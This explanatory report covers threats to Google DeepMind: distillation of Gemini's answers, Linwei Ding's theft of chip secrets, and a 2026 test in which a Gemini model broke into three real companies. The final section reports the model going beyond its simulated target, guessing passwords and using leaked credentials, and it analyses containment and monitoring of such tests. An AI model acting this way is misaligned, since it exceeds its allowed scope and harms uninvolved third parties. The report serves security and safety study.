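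There is little public evidence of intelligence work aimed specifically at DeepMind's staff or research systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. That is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only known groups and attacks that GTIG noticed. It is also unclear whether tricking a DeepMind researcher into revealing a password would count as a direct attack on a model. Google does not appear to have published a case of GTIG catching hackers who targeted DeepMind's employees.

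### How Gemini's answers become training data

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to questions. The developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains. The technique has many legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, used it to make smaller versions of its own best model, and Google Cloud offers customers a way to do it. But Google's terms of service forbid distilling Gemini without permission.

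A useful collection of answers can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

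Distillers particularly want the reasoning a model produces before it answers. A final answer gives the student model a correct result, while the reasoning also shows it a method it can apply to other problems. Gemini normally gives users only a summary of its reasoning, which leaves distillers less to copy.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning. The attackers instructed Gemini to think in the same language as the user's question. Their questions covered many kinds of tasks, and GTIG concluded that the attackers probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

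GTIG did not name the attackers or describe the signs that revealed them. It also did not say how many of the prompts received ordinary answers, which would have been of some use to the attackers even without the reasoning. If most prompts did, the attackers collected many times more material than the Shanghai researchers used.

Google also has defences that can make a student model perform worse. GTIG gave no details, but they presumably change answers in ways that matter little to a human reader and more to a model in training. Limits on outgoing data, which could slow the theft of weights, would be useless against this kind of copying, because 100,000 answers of 750 words take up only about 450 megabytes.

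### The US advisory on six Chinese companies

GTIG blamed distillation on companies and researchers around the world. A joint warning from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI on 8 September 2026 was more specific. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

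The agencies linked three of the six companies to Gemini. The table lists the skills each company sought from American models in general, because the agencies did not separate out what came from Gemini.

| Company | Gemini models it used | Some of the skills it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Previews of 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and an image model | Mathematics, software engineering |
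| MiniMax | Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |

Some of the dates in the accusation don't match. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek first released both before Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, so Gemini 2.5's answers can only have gone into later versions. The list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. These problems are a reason not to rely too heavily on the list of models, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

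The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns.

The advisory is more useful on how the companies get access. Some buy it from resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models and hide where the requests came from. Others share premium subscriptions among many employees, or go through cloud providers and services that offer many companies' models in one place. If one route stops working, their software automatically switches to another. They also test whether the American company has started giving them worse answers. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new model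 from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, within 24 hours of the model's release.

The agencies recommended three responses:

- Companies should look for unusual accounts, such as a new one that immediately uses its full allowance or a personal subscription with a whole firm's traffic.
- They should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning, without telling them.
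- AI developers, cloud providers and resellers should share what they see, because each of them sees only part of a campaign.

An earlier case shows why sharing could help. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not say who would organise the sharing among competing companies, or what legal protection they would have.

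### The Chinese reply and the argument over how much distillation explains

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

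Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private, according to AsiaOne. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

The charge of a double standard has some force. The ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Building on an open model is different, though, because its developer has published the weights for others to use. Google has not given anyone permission to train a rival on Gemini's answers.

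Sources also disagree on whether distillation is theft. Google (2026) calls it a type of corporate espionage and says it may take legal action against people who do it. Reuters, in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, reported that distillation itself is not illegal. Breaking a company's terms of service can still have legal consequences, and using stolen logins is more serious.

The larger disagreement is over how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the American security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, took a view closer to theirs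 than to the official's, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

Reuters based its investigation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common in Chinese industry but not how much it improved the leading models. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The best test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models. Only the Chinese developers could run that test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. The public evidence therefore does not establish that distillation is the main reason, although distillation probably saved the companies considerable time and money.

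### How distillation differs from stealing the weights

Unlike someone who steals Gemini's weights, a distiller doesn't get the model itself. They get a collection of text and still need another model to train on it, and that model will have some of Gemini's skills but not others. But a distiller uses the same public product as any customer, so they don't have to get past Google's controls on employees and servers, such as BeyondCorp, armed guards and locked racks.

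Google can defend against distillation in two main ways. It can check who customers are, limit how much they can use and close suspicious accounts. It can also choose whether Gemini shows a full chain of reasoning, a summary or a slightly altered answer. Both methods also affect honest customers, because stricter checks make the product harder to use and a shorter explanation may be less helpful.

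Google can also recover from distillation better than from theft. Closing a distiller's account stops it from collecting more answers, though it keeps the ones it already has. When Google releases a better Gemini, the distiller has to start again to keep up. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios doubted in April that the abilities of models built this way would hold up as developers got better at detecting distillation.

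But someone who distills Gemini, like someone who steals it, doesn't have to keep its safeguards. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, Anthropic has argued that illicitly distilled models lack necessary protections and so endanger national security.

### What Google can see and what still gets through

GTIG and DeepMind can compare requests across all of Gemini's accounts, which matters because a single account may look innocent. Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could make that many. The accounts stand out only when compared, because thousands of them show similar questions, similar payment methods or a switch to a new model at the same time. GTIG also knows how the resellers work. In May, it described services that open accounts automatically, use up the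 free trials and then open new ones.

Even a good detector will make many mistakes, because distillers are rare. Suppose distillers ran 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts. A detector that caught 90% of those accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would catch 21,600 distiller accounts, but also flag nearly 100,000 belonging to honest customers. If Google closed every flagged account, it would lose a lot of business. If it quietly gave them worse answers instead, as the US agencies recommend for suspected distillers, honest customers might never find out why Gemini had become less useful.

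Some distillers can buy other people's conversations with Gemini instead of questioning it themselves. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this method much harder to stop than direct requests. The original user may be a customer with a genuine task, so Google would have no suspicious account to close. Google could still limit what buyers get by hiding Gemini's full reasoning from all users.

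Distillers also switch from one company's models to another's. In early December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distil the latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to distil theirs. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, DeepMind had noticed unusual demand for two of the models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, in patterns that matched distillation. It was closing suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Google had not commented publicly.

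If the report is right, Google can detect at least some of the copying but had not made Gemini unattractive to distillers. Developers may have chosen Gemini because its defences were weaker than its rivals', or because it was the best model they could still access. Either way, better enforcement at one company can send distillers to another, so companies have good reason to share information about them.

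GTIG similarly can't see everything hackers do. It can read their requests when they use Gemini, but *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China now run AI on computing power stolen from their victims, where outsiders can monitor less of their activity. Hackers could also run a student model trained on Gemini's answers there. They would then need Gemini less, and Google would lose some of the early warnings it gets from their requests.

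## Linwei Ding's theft of Google's AI hardware secrets

In 2022 and 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. While working there, he also secretly joined one Chinese company and founded another. A jury convicted him in January 2026. To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors had to show that Google had tried to keep the files secret, so the court record describes Google's internal controls in unusual detail.

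Ding worked for Google outside DeepMind, and he took documents rather than model weights. The case is still relevant to DeepMind because Google trains Gemini on the kind of hardware those documents describe, and some of DeepMind's unpublished research is also in documents.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his duties included writing programs that make GPUs work efficiently. The job gave him permission to read confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and about the AI models they supported.

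Ding started copying material from Google's documents on 21 May 2022. He pasted it into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. They did not explain why in the indictment, but monitoring software can probably recognise a known file, or a confidentiality label on it, more easily than a new PDF containing the same text.

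The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover the internal specifications of Google's TPU chips, the machines built around them, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's systems for GPUs, which it buys from another company. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that Google wanted some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

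Published figures for the size of the theft vary. At a hearing, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors asked the jury to treat only 105 of these documents as trade secrets.

### The two Chinese companies

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu wanted to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Ding travelled to China in October 2022, stayed for nearly five months and met investors on the company's behalf.

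By the end of May 2023, he had also founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips, much like the system central to Google's data centres. That November, he pitched the company to investors in Beijing at a conference run by the startup programme MiraclePlus. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), he also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company.

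It is less clear whether anyone else received the files. The FBI found more than 1,000 of them in Ding's cloud account, and he had also downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors replied that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. The timing is good evidence of why he wanted the documents, but it doesn't show that the investors saw them.

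### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while in China. By 8 December, an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, and did not mention the earlier uploads.

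Google had logs of those uploads but apparently didn't search them then. On 14 December, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, and so after signing the statement, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

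Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when he was in China. The employee, a former intern of Ding's, said Ding had asked for this.

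Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight. Law360's *USA v. Ding* dates his arrest to 6 March.

About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. The search that uncovered the main theft followed a public sales pitch, so a thief who kept his plans quiet might have gone undetected for much longer.

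### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each of the seven categories of secrets. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to find him guilty on all 14 counts.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They pointed to an application he prepared in December 2023 for a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. They also cited a Zhisuan memo about selling to state agencies and universities.

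Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about the timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter. After the trial, prosecutors argued that Ding's download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

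On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that there was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had only developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

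The seven theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes an earlier order in which Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although the maximum for each theft count is ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reported two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The restitution is close to a year's salary at the rate Rongshu offered. The penalty may do little to deter an engineer considering a similar theft.

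The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

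### How well Google guarded the documents

A document counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and its secrecy has economic value. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents failed these tests. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Alphabet had roughly 180,000 employees at the time.

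The lawyers also criticized Google's labelling. They said that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a picture of a cartoon "Confidential". They added that Google had already published some of the technology in patents. Another of Ding's lawyers, Lora Krsulich, compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on its infrastructure.

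Prosecutors said in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. This is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure, unless Google restricted some of the documents and left many others open. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

The jury convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, and in doing so accepted that Google's precautions were reasonable. But the law does not require precautions strong enough to stop a thief. A document that 160,000 people can open may still qualify as a trade secret, even though nobody could realistically monitor that many readers.

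The indictment lists the controls Google had at the time. The table shows how each performed against Ding.

| Control | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor sign-in and device checks | Ding had a valid login and a Google laptop | Never in the way |
| Guards and badge-controlled doors | Ding was allowed into the building and took the files over the network | Never in the way |
| Limits on who could open sensitive documents | His job gave him access | Never in the way |
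| Monitoring of data transfers | It missed nearly a year of uploads; Google detected another upload in December 2023 | Failed at first, then worked late |
| Logs of network activity | They revealed the earlier uploads once Google searched them | Worked late |
| Badge records | Another employee scanned Ding's badge | Failed |
| Cameras at the entrance | Footage exposed the badge trick | Worked late |
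| Restricted network access from China | Ding uploaded files while he was there | Failed |
| Confidentiality agreement, code of conduct and training | Ding signed the agreement and the code, and broke both | Failed |
| Signed statement that he had deleted the files | Ding kept them | Failed |
| Suspension and remote locking of the laptop | Google used both the day it found the uploads | Worked late |

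BeyondCorp, the access system Google built after the 2009 hack, worked as designed when it gave Ding access, because he was an authorised person on an authorised device. The most serious failures came after he opened the documents. The transfer monitoring missed the copying, and the investigator who questioned him in December apparently did not check what else he had uploaded. A search that week could have exposed the theft before he downloaded the secrets to his own computer.

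Google also had an alarm for "impossible" locations, which alerted the security team when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. It should have gone off when Ding's badge was scanned in California while he was online in China. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether it did, or how Google discovered the December upload.

Tighter limits on access might have reduced the loss. Ding's described duties centred on GPUs, yet three of the seven categories concerned TPUs. If Google had restricted detailed TPU designs to the teams that worked on them, he might have taken far fewer of them. He would still have had the GPU material, because he needed it for his job.

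### RAND's five levels for protecting insights

The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers the closely related problem of protecting algorithmic insights. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attackers that RAND uses for model weights. Each level builds on suitable protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

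| Levels | Attackers | What protection involves | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Amateurs and professional hackers looking for easy targets | Basic security and established industry practice; ISL2 begins to divide up information | Little extra burden |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers | Substantial, but workable in an ordinary company |
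| ISL4 and ISL5 | States, up to the most capable | Isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the whole organisation works, and may need government help |

The main principle from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that fewer people know a whole method. One researcher might know how Google prepares Gemini's training data, for example, and another how it schedules the training run. If either leaves or takes a bribe, the damage is smaller. But research often advances when people combine ideas from different areas, so the division may slow honest staff.

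Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, some technical and others that exploit people or weak procedures. The study's participants rated several non-technical routes, including human sources, as highly feasible for all five classes of attackers. Even an amateur may therefore have a realistic chance of learning something from a careless employee. Staff can also reveal an insight by accident, for example in a conference talk.

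Insights are harder to protect than weights because a company can't confine them to a few secured servers. Researchers must understand a method to improve it, so it ends up on their machines, in their messages and in their memories. An attacker might learn the method just by glimpsing a screen.

Ding's theft fits this scale only approximately, because chip specifications are not algorithmic insights, although software that makes thousands of chips work together efficiently comes close. As an insider, he is the kind of attacker that ISL3 should probably stop. Google already had some of what ISL3 requires, including confidentiality labels and analysts who looked for suspicious staff behaviour. But if the defence's account of the labels and the 160,000 readers is right, Google's protection of many of these documents was closer to ISL2.

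This judgement rests on one successful theft. Google may have stopped other insiders without publicity, and no security level guarantees that every attempt will be stopped. Still, Chhabria's description of the theft as feeble makes its success more worrying. Ding had no team or specialised hacking tools, and much of his method was copying and pasting.

### What carries over to DeepMind

Ding's method would work on a research memo as well as on a chip specification. Google's central teams monitor the networks DeepMind uses, so the gap Ding found in 2022 may have exposed DeepMind's documents too. Google may well have closed it since then, and DeepMind may restrict its most valuable research more tightly than Google restricted its hardware documents. But the case shows that a company with excellent defences against outsiders may not notice an employee copying text.

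The case shows much less about the safety of Gemini's weights. They run to terabytes, which is too much to paste into a notes app, and moving them would produce far more traffic than Ding's PDFs did. Someone trying to steal them would also face the controls on jobs and storage in Google's data centres, which Ding never had to defeat. Ding was allowed to read confidential information about AI models, but that doesn't show that he could open the weights.

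Google recorded Ding's uploads but didn't act on the records for months. Logs of access to Gemini's checkpoints could go unread in the same way, and a delay there would do more harm because Google can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

### Screening, publication limits and employment terms

Google first protects against insiders by checking people before hiring them. In its public security documentation, Google Cloud describes checks on education, previous jobs and references, and criminal, credit and immigration checks where local law allows. These can catch an applicant with a false history, but they probably would not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined. The government-standard vetting that RAND associates with its highest security levels usually includes repeated checks on finances and foreign contacts. These might have uncovered Ding's job at Rongshu,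 but they would also intrude on the privacy of thousands of honest employees.

DeepMind can also keep a method secret by not publishing it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers, including with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If six months of secrecy covered all of DeepMind's advances and rivals made none of their own, it would save DeepMind about 40% in computing power relative to them, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The real advantage is smaller because rivals do make advances. An embargo also doesn't stop researchers who already know the method from sharing it, and it slows outside scientists who could build on the work or find mistakes in it.

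Employment contracts cover some of what employees do with that knowledge. Every Google employee must agree to keep confidential information secret, to return or destroy it when they leave, and to avoid outside business that conflicts with Google's. Ding agreed to these terms in 2019. His signature helped prosecutors show that Google had tried to protect its secrets, but the rule on outside business was of little use while he hid his other jobs.

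A non-compete clause goes further by delaying a researcher's move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had clauses lasting up to a year, during which Google kept paying them. Google said it used such clauses selectively. California law makes most non-competes unenforceable, so DeepMind has less power to delay researchers who work there.

Even where the clauses apply, they give only temporary protection, because some of what a researcher remembers will still be useful after a year. A confidentiality agreement still forbids sharing Google's secrets, but it is hard to enforce when a researcher moves to a competitor and recommends one approach over another. A researcher who leaves with only an idea creates no record like the file uploads that Google could search in Ding's case.

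## The 2026 test in which a Gemini model broke into other companies' systems

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking ability. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test, which should have stayed inside a closed environment with a fictional target. Google apparently lost nothing, unlike in the thefts by the Aurora hackers and Linwei Ding, but the model's actions affected outsiders. This case is therefore about keeping an experiment contained rather than preventing theft from Google.

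### What happened in May

Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States and tests models for several leading AI developers before release. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Gemini test as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The exercise became a real attack because Irregular had left internet access on by accident and had given its invented target a name that an existing business already used.

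Gemini got into one company by trying likely passwords until it hit on the right one. To enter the other two, it used login details that it had found in a public code repository. Google says the model stopped each time once it recognised that it had reached a real company. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model did not retrieve any information. Google had not named the three companies or the version of Gemini as of 20 September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

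Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August before Google had confirmed its case, gives more detail. It doesn't name Google, but a spokesperson later told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues. Irregular traces the problem to one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's database. The model had to explore the company's systems, find keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions gave the target's name and the simulated company's internal addresses.

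In nearly all runs, models stayed inside the simulation. In a few, they targeted the real website with the same name without being instructed to. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names don't belong to anyone, but it missed this one because the website was not widely known.

The accounts of Irregular and Google don't match exactly. Irregular describes one real website that several models attacked and a second, similarly named one that a single model reached, whereas Google mentions three companies. Irregular also says that some models exploited flaws, extracted credentials and got into a live database, but doesn't say whose models they were. Google's claim that Gemini did no damage may be correct, but outsiders would need the test transcripts to check it.

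### Who noticed, and whom they told

Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusions for about two months. The discovery followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
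| Late July | Irregular tells Google and the other affected developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three cases of its own from third-party tests |
| August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reports the Gemini case and Google confirms it |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing transcripts of earlier tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), urged other developers to do the same. According to Senjo's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google learned of its cases from Irregular. If Google had its own transcripts of the May test, the evidence in them went unread for two months, much as the logs of Ding's uploads had gone unread.

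Google first confirmed the case publicly about seven weeks later, when the Journal asked about it. It had decided that the incident did not require public disclosure. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", so readers at the time had little reason to suspect that another developer was involved.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew, but she did not say when they found out. Coverage by Sabin, Kerns and TechSpot includes no comment from the companies and doesn't mention any report to the authorities.

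Google could have reported the incident without the public knowing. California requires large AI developers to send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (CalMatters, 2025), but the law exempts reports of "critical safety incidents" from public records requests (text published by Counsel Stack). It is unclear whether this test met the legal definition of such an incident.

### Google's explanation and its critics

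Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and said it was not misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Adkins as saying, "In this case, the model acted appropriately." Senjo reports that Google also compared the incident to a bug bounty.

That comparison to a bug bounty is weak, because people in a bug bounty have the owner's permission and follow rules about which systems they may attack. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that these three companies had invited anyone to attack them.

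Google has a better argument about misalignment. The model's task was to hack a company with that name, and it apparently gave up when it recognised its mistake. A model trying to cause harm would presumably have continued. But stopping doesn't show that the model was right to start. If Gemini had the instructions that Irregular describes, it already had the simulated target's addresses and went elsewhere anyway. A human tester who found a second company with the same name ought to ask the client before guessing its passwords. Bot Mutiny notes that Adkins did not explain why breaking out of the test and attacking outsiders didn't count as misalignment.

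Outside experts and journalists also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Jack Cable, chief executive of the AI security company Corridor, told the Journal that the underlying problem was models exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) blamed the management of a supplier. Irregular had confirmed that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue. On this view, one badly configured test environment caused all four breaches, and the public was wrong to think that each developer had lost control of its model.

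Constantin's explanation accounts for the open internet connection, but not for why the model used it to attack outside systems in a few runs when it didn't in almost all the others. Cable's concern therefore remains relevant, even though the immediate cause was a human mistake.

Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Adkins added that the events showed the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that this model had acted responsibly. Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs and began expanding its manual checks of models' actions. It also plans to check before each run that its fictional names still don't match real ones. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

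### Where the test ran and which controls applied

The test went wrong at a contractor, not in Google's production environment or on DeepMind's research machines. Kerns reports that Irregular meant to keep the exercise on its own servers.

It is less clear where Gemini itself was running. A language model only produces text, such as a command to load a web page, and a separate program carries out the command and returns the result to the model. That program and the simulated company were presumably on Irregular's machines, but Gemini's weights could have been somewhere else. Irregular most likely sent its requests to a copy of Gemini in Google's data centres, as Google's customers do, but the published accounts don't confirm this.

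If that is how it worked, Google's usual controls, from Titan's check of the machine to the rules on which jobs may read the files, protected the weights throughout the test but had no effect on the commands that Irregular's machines ran. BeyondCorp would not have checked a contractor's program contacting another company's website. Binary Authorization for Borg didn't apply either, because Gemini wrote the commands during the test and they didn't run on Borg. The traffic between Irregular and the three companies probably never crossed the networks that Google's security staff monitor.

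Gemini's training to refuse harmful hacking requests normally applies wherever people use it. But developers switch off such safeguards in these tests to measure a model's full ability, according to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that Semafor reported. Google probably did the same for Gemini, though this detail isn't in the reports on its case.

Nothing public suggests that the incident exposed Gemini's weights or any Google system. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. If the weights stayed in Google's data centres, the model could not have copied them to an outside server, because the test gave it no access to the files. The risk would have been much greater if Google had given Irregular a copy of the weights to run, because Irregular was wrong about whether its test environment had internet access.

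### Keeping an experiment in

Most of the protections Google built after Aurora are designed to stop intruders from getting in or moving around inside. In the May test, an authorised program endangered people outside while doing its assigned job. Irregular says that most security systems protect the organisation that runs them, and that few tools protect third parties from an AI model skilled at hacking. Strong defences against intruders therefore don't guarantee that a company's own experiments will stay contained.

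Containment requires strict control of outgoing connections. If Irregular had allowed only approved ones, as Google does in Private AI Compute, both of its mistakes would have been harmless. The model might still have tried to reach the real company's website, but its requests would not have left the test environment.

Using safer addresses in tests would also help. Internet standards reserve some address endings, such as ".test", that no public website can use. But a model may recognise such an address as fake and behave differently than it would in a real attack.

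Monitoring is harder in a hacking test than in an office because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything it does. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. For example, 5,000 runs of 300 steps each would produce 1.5 million steps to review. An alarm based on where traffic is going would be more useful, because in an environment with no approved internet connection, a single attempt to contact an outside address shows that something is wrong.

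Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Developers run a lot of simulations, so incidents this rare can still occur. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. If four developers each ran 5,000, the chance of at least one incident among them would be about 86%. A test environment therefore has to be safe even when a model does something it almost never does.

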